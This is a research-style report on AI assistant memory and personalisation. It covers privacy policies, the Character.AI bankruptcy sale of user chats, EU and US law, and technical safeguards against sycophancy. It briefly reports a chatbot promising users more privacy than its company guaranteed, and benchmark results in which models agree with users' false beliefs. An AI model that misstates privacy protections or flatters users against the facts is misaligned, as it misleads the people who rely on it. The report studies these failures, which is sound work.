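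OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It matched them to the subject of the conversation and could also use past chats, unless users turned that off. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Google does not use Gemini chats to select advertisements and promises to tell users clearly if that changes.

In the fullest independent audit of these policies, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford compared six American developers, including the four covered here. They concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, that some kept chats indefinitely, and that the policies often left out essential information. The audit is now a year old, and because it examined documents, it can't establish whether the companies' systems behave as described. Researchers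 have to study the products to find that out, as Dash and colleagues did when they found that ChatGPT sometimes saved a memory without displaying a notice.

### The sale of Character.AI

A policy binds the company that wrote it, but that company can fail. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and some users confided in them as friends or therapists. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell its assets, including users' chats.

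*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it allowed the sale of at least some chats. But when users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it made a firmer promise than the company had, telling them that it would share nothing without their explicit permission.

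A coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for a Character.ai sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the contract form the company filed in early November included none of them. On 16 November the company signed a $10 million deal with a firm called Smirks and Pangs. Under the terms Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, chats would pass to the buyer without new consent, the company's privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments after that.

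Forty-two attorneys general then objected to the sale. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the number of affected US accounts at more than 21 million, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could use the data however it liked. They also argued that Character.AI had told users it would never sell their information. The data included risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged, so the buyer would get inferences about people as well as their messages.

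Character.ai announced on 2 December that the same firm had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). User information will move with the platform so that people keep their characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. Both the transfer and the exclusion depend on a court hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects the sale to close around the end of the month.

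Excluding minors addresses the most emotive part of the objection but still leaves about 19 million American accounts. It also protects a child who gave a false age only if the company has identified the account as a child's. The company says this is not a sale to a data buyer, which is partly fair, because many users would be upset to lose years of conversation. But a new owner can do more with chats than display them. The firm says it is committed to Character.AI's privacy standards, and the court's order will determine how much of that commitment is enforceable. The buyer also gets the AI models. If chats helped to train them, deleting an account now will not undo that training.

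### What European law requires

The GDPR covers collection and inference better than any other law discussed here. A company must tell people why it uses their data, on what legal basis, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide how long to keep it. People can also demand a copy of their data, which the company must normally provide within a month. Personal data can include inferences, so Julia could ask for the assistant's record that she is pregnant as well as for her own messages.

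In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data which reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly still count as sensitive. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that this is true whether or not the information revealed is correct. That helps Julia, because data suggesting she was pregnant would count as sensitive even though it was her sister who was pregnant. A company generally needs explicit consent to use such data, unless a narrow exception applies.

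People's right to stop a company from using their data depends on the legal basis the company has chosen. If it relies on consent, they can withdraw that consent at any time. If it relies on its "legitimate interests", they can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If they object to direct marketing, it must always stop. Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory and on legitimate interests for improving its models, so a European user who wants to end both has to withdraw consent for the first and object to the second. Google also lists legitimate interests as its basis for using past conversations to make answers more relevant, which makes it hard for users to tell this use apart from Memory.

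The GDPR only weakly regulates an assistant's individual answers. It defines profiling broadly, as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, and an assistant's notes about a user's health or interests would usually qualify. But its strongest protections concern fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2025, the Court of Justice held that a woman who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data. One acceptable way to provide this might be to explain how far different data would have changed the result. This is similar to rerunning a request without a memory, and Julia needs just this kind of explanation. But leaving a sauna out of a weekend plan would hardly count as a decision with significant effects.

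The EU AI Act focuses less on personal data. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, to seriously distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that used a lonely user's profile to talk him into ruinous purchases might break this rule. Ordinary flattery probably would not, because both the distortion and the harm must be serious enough.

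Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. In the official template for the summary, developers state whether they trained on data from users. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly postpone rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, to as late as December 2027, and do not change the dates for these two duties.

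The planned Digital Fairness Act could address the problem more directly, since the European Commission's 2025 consultation covered unfair personalisation as well as manipulative and addictive design. The Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act places no duties on assistant providers yet.

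### What American law requires

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so companies are held mainly to their own promises. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid to have the data destroyed. In 2005 Congress changed bankruptcy law. If a company's policy forbids the transfer of personal information, a sale must now either fit the policy or be approved by a judge. The judge can approve it only after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed, and only if nobody has shown that the sale would break other laws. Because these rules depend on whether the policy forbids the transfer, the ambiguity of Character.AI's policy matters, and the court did appoint an ombudsman.

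California goes further by letting residents ask a company to tell them what data it holds about them, and to correct or delete it. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this right to know includes inferences the company has drawn itself. A transfer of data in a bankruptcy does not count as a sale under this law, but a new owner must notify people before using the data in a way that departs from the original promises. Since January 2026, another California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information.

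California's new rules on automated decisions apply to decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care in which a machine replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. From January 2027, companies that use such systems must give notice beforehand, explain the logic on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. The rules would cover a model that screens Julia's job application, but not the personalised answers of an assistant that helps her write it.

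The state's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law applies to systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Memory makes it easier to sustain a relationship, so adding it could bring a general assistant closer to this definition. However, the law does not require companies to disclose what a companion remembers.

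| Law | Collection | Inference | Use in an answer | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes | Mainly for significant decisions | Yes, for personal data |
| EU AI Act | No | Not for ordinary chats | Harmful manipulation; notice that it is AI | Public summary of the data |
| US federal consumer law | If the company deceives users or acts unfairly | Same | Same | Same |
| California privacy and AI laws | Yes | Yes | Significant decisions, from 2027 | Notice and a public summary |
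| California companion law | No | No | Notice that it is AI; safety procedures | No |

The duties in the third column, which cover the use of information about the user in an answer, are the most limited. People in Europe or California can probably find out that an assistant has inferred they are pregnant, but they have no clear right to learn whether that inference changed a particular answer.

### Do notices help anyone?

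Most of these laws rely on disclosure, but people rarely read what companies disclose. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that an American would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every new website they visited. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 university students to join a made-up social network. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The terms of service included a clause requiring users to give up their first-born child, and 98% of the students missed it.

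Defenders of notices reply that these were the wrong notices, shown at the wrong time. *The Impact of Timing on the Salience of Smartphone App Privacy Notices* (Balebako, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) showed people the same notice either in the app store or around the time they used the app. People remembered it significantly better when it appeared while they were using the app. *Your Location Has Been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) found that notices can change behaviour as well as memory. When phone users received messages like the one in the title, 95% reviewed their apps' permissions and 58% restricted some of them. However, the study had only 23 participants, and the messages came with a tool for acting on them.

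Shortening a notice is not enough by itself. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested simpler wording and warning labels on people who were about to answer intimate questions. Neither noticeably changed what people understood or revealed. Timing also matters. In an experiment by Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2013), reported in *Sleights of Privacy*, a 15-second delay between a notice and the decision cancelled the notice's effect.

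None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, but their results support showing a brief notice, with an undo button, when an assistant saves something. Such notices need not interrupt users often. The ChatGPT users whose memories Dash and colleagues examined had about 32 entries each, built up over at least 100 conversations. A notice for every entry would have appeared less than once every three conversations on average. A notice only for especially sensitive data, which made up about 7% of entries, would have appeared about twice in all. Claude shows this kind of notice for sensitive topics. It may be harder to add one to ChatGPT's newer memory, which rewrites a profile in the background, because there may be no single moment at which the user could object.

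Even a well-timed notice is of little use if users have no choice. Meta began notifying people in October 2025 that their conversations with its assistant would shape advertising, but users who objected could only stop using it. Long policies can be useful even if very few users read them, because regulators and journalists do. The attorneys general could challenge the sale of Character.AI's chats partly because the company had put its promises in writing.

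## Limits on personalisation and how well they work

The law rarely restricts how an assistant uses a profile in an ordinary answer, so companies make most decisions about this. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk and colleagues proposed a way to divide these decisions among states, companies and users.

### Who decides what

Their framework has three levels:

- **Fixed limits** cover responses that are very likely to be illegal under national or international law, such as terrorist material and threats of violence. The company that provides the model must enforce them for everyone.
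- **Company rules** reflect the values of the model's provider, or of another company that builds a product on the model. They can forbid something, such as abusive messages, or require something, such as several viewpoints on whether cannabis should be legal.
- **User choices** cover whatever the law and the companies leave open, such as tone and reading level.

A lower level cannot override a higher one. If the provider blocks advice on making bombs, neither a company using its model nor a user can unblock it.

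Suppose Kofi asks his assistant for news from left-wing outlets only. One-sided news is legal, so the fixed limits don't apply. The company could refuse, agree, or agree on condition that the assistant labels the digest as one-sided and lists big stories that those outlets skipped. Kofi picks the outlets within the company's rules, which will differ between companies. Kirk and colleagues (2024) expect that one developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist positions.

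Another user, Lena, can legally tell her assistant never to contradict her, but that instruction covers several kinds of contradiction. A company could let her rule out criticism of her poems and still require the assistant to correct her when she misremembers the safe dose of a painkiller.

The framework specifies who decides on limits but not what they should decide, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they give no full set of principles for sorting limits into levels. They also expect enforcement to be difficult, because a model that keeps adapting to millions of people is hard to audit, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly available model without the provider's rules.

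### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about flattery

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), which sets out the company's rules, states that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override any principle above the "guideline" level. Guidelines are defaults that a user can change. Whether Kofi gets his one-sided digest therefore depends on how high OpenAI ranks balance.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced an update that promised users more customisation within guardrails and addressed flattery. Under the update, ChatGPT should give the same facts however someone phrases a question, offer honest criticism instead of empty praise, and politely correct false statements. Lena could therefore ask for a gentler tone, but this should not change facts such as a recommended dose.

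Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses to train Claude. The document generally puts honesty and other ethical behaviour ahead of helpfulness when they conflict. Claude is meant to avoid flattery and to encourage reliance only where the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Users can still change some defaults, for example by asking for blunt feedback.

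Models don't always behave as these documents describe. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 200 cases in which a stored belief or trait could pull an answer away from the facts. The median model failed 97.8% of them. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released after the October version of its rules, did best but still failed 59%. Like the benchmark's leakage cases, these were chosen to be difficult and scored strictly, so failure rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. Newer models may also do better.

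### Withholding personal details from factual questions

Developers can also build limits into the system itself. The table shows whom researchers have tested these safeguards on.

| Safeguard | Simulated users | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding memories | Most of the evidence | Cautious instructions only |
| Personalising style but not substance | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence |
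| Asking before storing | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence |
| Letting preferences expire | Benchmark cases | Little direct evidence |
| Adding a missing view | Little direct evidence | Yes, but without stored profiles |
| Readable profiles | Not needed | Past choices, but no corrections by users |
| Testing with and without personal context | Yes | One study of 87 people |

An assistant that never sees a user's opinion on an issue can't flatter them about it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile did the most harm when placed directly before the question. They suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. But some factual questions require personal details. For example, how much ibuprofen someone can safely take depends on whether they have kidney disease. A good filter for profiles therefore has to separate facts about the user from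 the user's beliefs.

Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, built a filter for an assistant's memories of its user. A language model labels each memory as a belief, a preference, a fact about the user or unclear, and classifies the user's question as calling for an objective or a personal answer. The system then keeps, drops or rewrites the memory according to a fixed table. A rewritten belief carries a warning that it is not an established fact.

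On four small open models, the filter reduced agreement with users' false beliefs about facts. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44.0% accuracy across five kinds of task with the filter, and 13.5% when the researchers removed every memory, because some of the tasks can't be done without one. The filter helped much less when a memory contradicted evidence supplied with the question, and three of the four models still followed the memory at least 80% of the time. The filter also had no consistent advantage over adding a warning to every memory, which is easier to build.

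Pulipaka and colleagues' similarity filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but its strictest setting lost nearly all the useful memories. When they had a language model choose the relevant memories instead, leakage between unrelated topics fell from 50% to 31%, and failures on useful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. But sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a user's belief about a subject looks highly relevant to a question about it. When Hugo asks about bypasses, for example, a note that he supports the bypass could do harm, but it would pass any relevance test.

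Changing the instructions takes fewer resources than adding a filter. Pulipaka and colleagues found the best balance with a prompt that an automated process had revised based on models' failures. The prompt included instructions to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

Hu and colleagues tested five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model answered, using two models and four memory systems. The strongest methods improved scores for over-personalisation by up to 20%, but made the assistant up to 8.5% worse at using past conversations. The milder methods kept that ability stable, but improved over-personalisation scores by at most 6.7%.

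Those experiments all used simulated users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is the nearest test with real people, who chose answers with memory only slightly more often than answers without it when the system had cautious instructions. Another possible filter from the same study is to write both answers and show the one with memory only if a model trained on people's choices predicts that the user will prefer it. That model was 72.8% accurate overall and 88.8% accurate on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident.

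However, it reached 67.0% using only features such as response length and headings, and 62.5% using only features of how the responses handled memory. Such a filter would partly favour good formatting. The researchers have not yet used it to steer an assistant, and writing every answer twice would roughly double the cost.

### Personalising style but not substance

A simpler rule would let the profile change how the assistant writes but not what it claims. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, call these presentation and content. They point out that when a person picks one of two responses, the choice alone doesn't show whether presentation or content decided it. If Ana picks a short answer that also opposes a new tax, the system could record a taste for brevity or a political opinion.

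Changing an assistant's style can also change the substance of its answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small model with an automatic judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another model wrote the judge's criteria, and those for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". Across 20 values, the trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite of each value. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, a developer who offers a "supportive" style should specify that it can change the wording of an answer but not the facts.

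If applied strictly, the rule would also exclude useful details, such as the photographer's housing and the peanut allergy, along with Hugo's politics. A better version would allow style and facts about the user's circumstances but exclude opinions.

### Asking first, and forgetting later

A model usually decides what a memory system keeps. One prompt reproduced in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) tells the model to store durable information, such as a recurring goal or a constraint, and to skip one-off facts. The title suggests that feedback on these decisions is late and incomplete, presumably because a fact the system never stored can't prove useful.

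Asking the user would give an immediate answer and could also settle how widely a preference applies. When Eva asked for a nurse's explanation of a blood thinner, the assistant could have asked whether she wanted this for all drugs, for everything medical or just this once. The first or last answer would have stopped the assistant from applying the note to her question about the immune system. But asking interrupts the user, and people who skip privacy policies will probably also approve memory requests without reading them. It therefore makes sense to ask only about sensitive details and preferences that would affect many answers.

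A stored preference can also go out of date. Take the beginner in statistics who wants every term explained. Suppose she chose the fuller explanation 8 times out of 8 a year ago and the shorter one 3 times out of 3 this month. If her estimate is shrunk towards a group average of 50%, weighted as ten observations, her preference for full explanations is (8 + 5) / (11 + 10), or 62%. If choices also lose half their weight every six months, the eight old ones count as two, and the estimate falls to (2 + 5) / (5 + 10), or 47%, so the assistant would switch to shorter explanations.

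A recorded peanut allergy must not fade over time as a taste can, so the system needs different rules for constraints and tastes, or it could ask the user to confirm old entries. *PersonaMem-v3* includes tests of whether an agent avoids using preferences that are out of date or that the user has removed.

*Reglos* (2026), a design for a personal memory agent, limits personalisation by instructing the model not to use preferences marked as no longer true, and to avoid anything the user asked it to forget, even if the answer becomes more generic. The prompt lists the forgotten items so that the model can avoid them. This may prevent an unwelcome remark, but it doesn't delete them, and a user who asked the system to forget a bereavement might be dismayed to find it on the list.

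### Adding a view the user has not met

Kirk and colleagues' requirement to present several viewpoints would help Finn, who got an answer about coal plants that left out nuclear power. It would also counteract the feedback loop that can leave Gita with one view even though she has no preference. Suppose her first eight answers all presented view A, so the urn holds nine balls for A and one for B. If the assistant ignores the urn for one answer in five and picks a view at random, A's share will drift back towards 50%, but on average it will take about 310 more answers to fall from 90% to 70%. Deliberately presenting B a few times would work much faster.

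Leung and Urminsky's participants rated broad answers about as highly as narrow ones, which suggests that this safeguard barely reduces user satisfaction on some questions. It is harder to use when people hold strong opinions, since participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments thought a chatbot that challenged their views was highly biased. These studies did not use stored profiles.

Adding a view can also mislead. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, giving equal space to the claim that they do would make the answer less accurate. To know which views a user has not seen, the system would also have to track what they read, which means more profiling. Adding important missing views to everyone's answers avoids this extra profiling.

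### Profiles that users can read and correct

A list of numbers describing someone's taste is useless to that person, but they can read a paragraph and object to it. Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, writes such a paragraph from a person's past choices between responses:

1. A language model guesses which response the person chose and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess.
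2. It repeats this on ten random samples of the person's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same person.
3. The model turns these explanations into a written profile.
4. The system adds the past choices that are most useful as examples.

The researchers tested the method on the recorded choices of 131 real users of Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. The table shows the percentage of cases in which two sizes of Llama correctly predicted which response a person preferred.

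| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Profile | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Past choices | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Both | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |

The headline gain of 4.4 points compares the full method on the larger model with an imitation of ChatGPT's memory. On that model, all of the gain came from the past choices and none from the readable profile. The profile seemed to help the smaller model on Chatbot Arena, although the margins of error there are about 4 points either way. If the past choices mostly determine the predictions, a user could fix every mistake in the profile and see little change in the answers. A system that lets people edit the profile should therefore also drop any past choices that conflict with the edit.

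A readable profile isn't necessarily accurate either. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an assistant. GPT-4o mini judged that the larger model's profiles strongly matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a random user's statement 46–47% of the time, so many of the profiles must have been vague enough to fit almost anybody. In Chatbot Arena, the largest groups of profiles described people as liking analytical depth or structured information, descriptions that few users would bother to correct.

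The study did not test corrections by users, so it can't show how many people would make them or whether the answers they get would improve. Users can only correct what the system has already stored, whereas Attribution Shield is meant to keep sensitive details out of memory. Correction also doesn't protect against flattery that the user wants. Lena could write "never contradict me" into her profile, and the company rules would have to handle that instruction.

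### Testing with and without personal context

Before releasing a model, a company can ask it the same questions with and without a profile and compare the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with about 3,300 prompts. Adding a profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The average increase was 7 points, but a company that relied on that figure could badly misjudge its own product.

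The test should also include requests for which memory is useful. Some users should judge answers that draw on their own stored memories, because automatic judges tend to favour answers that use memory. Short tests may be good enough for the rest. When Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their cases at the end of longer conversations, failure rates stayed close to those for single questions. But a company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the memory system, and the tests can't detect gradual changes in what users believe.

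### Central control, paternalism and the demand for agreement

Critics can object that limits on personalisation give companies back the control it was supposed to loosen. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the 2025 version placed all its rules inside a chain of command, so whoever holds the top level can change the others. A provider's limits also bind every product built on its model. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI rejects a future in which a few people control AI, and presents its public rules as part of how to prevent it. Outsiders can criticise the rules once they are published, but they still have no say in them through publication alone.

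The objection is strong against limits on values, because a company that allowed only centrist politics would be imposing its own view, much as the early raters did. It is weaker against a rule that everyone gets the same facts, which would still let Kofi keep his outlets and Lena her gentle tone. Competition between providers also helps if people can take their memories with them when they switch.

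Correction can be paternalistic even when the assistant is right. Kirk and colleagues note that Mill's harm principle could permit any personalisation that hurts nobody else, which would protect Kofi's choice of news. They read Sandel and Habermas as saying that personal choices should also serve the common good, in which case Kofi's narrow range of news would matter because he votes. A reasonable reply to the charge of paternalism is that correcting someone differs from overruling them. If the assistant tells Lena once that her dose is too high, she can still ignore it, but if it says nothing, she doesn't get to decide. An assistant that silently leaves things out because the user might dislike them is also deciding for that person.

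This reply works for facts such as doses and dates, but not for matters of faith or taste, where repeated correction would be nagging. Assistants currently seem more likely to defer too much than too little. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without profiles, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of prompts from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. People like Lena therefore already get the least correction, even if they haven't asked for less.

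The commercial objection is that users may prefer agreement and pay for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between responses. In two, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, which sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, the margin was only 1.5 points. In all three, the two responses were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in the five-country collection.

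Demand for flattery is therefore modest, and it depends on who is choosing and why. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even rated a more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful. None of these studies measured what people pay for or which assistant they keep using for a year. If agreeing with users does attract business, a company that corrects its users will lose some of them to one that doesn't, and only a rule that binds every provider would remove that disadvantage. European law probably doesn't forbid ordinary flattery, so for now each company has to decide how much business it will risk by correcting its users.
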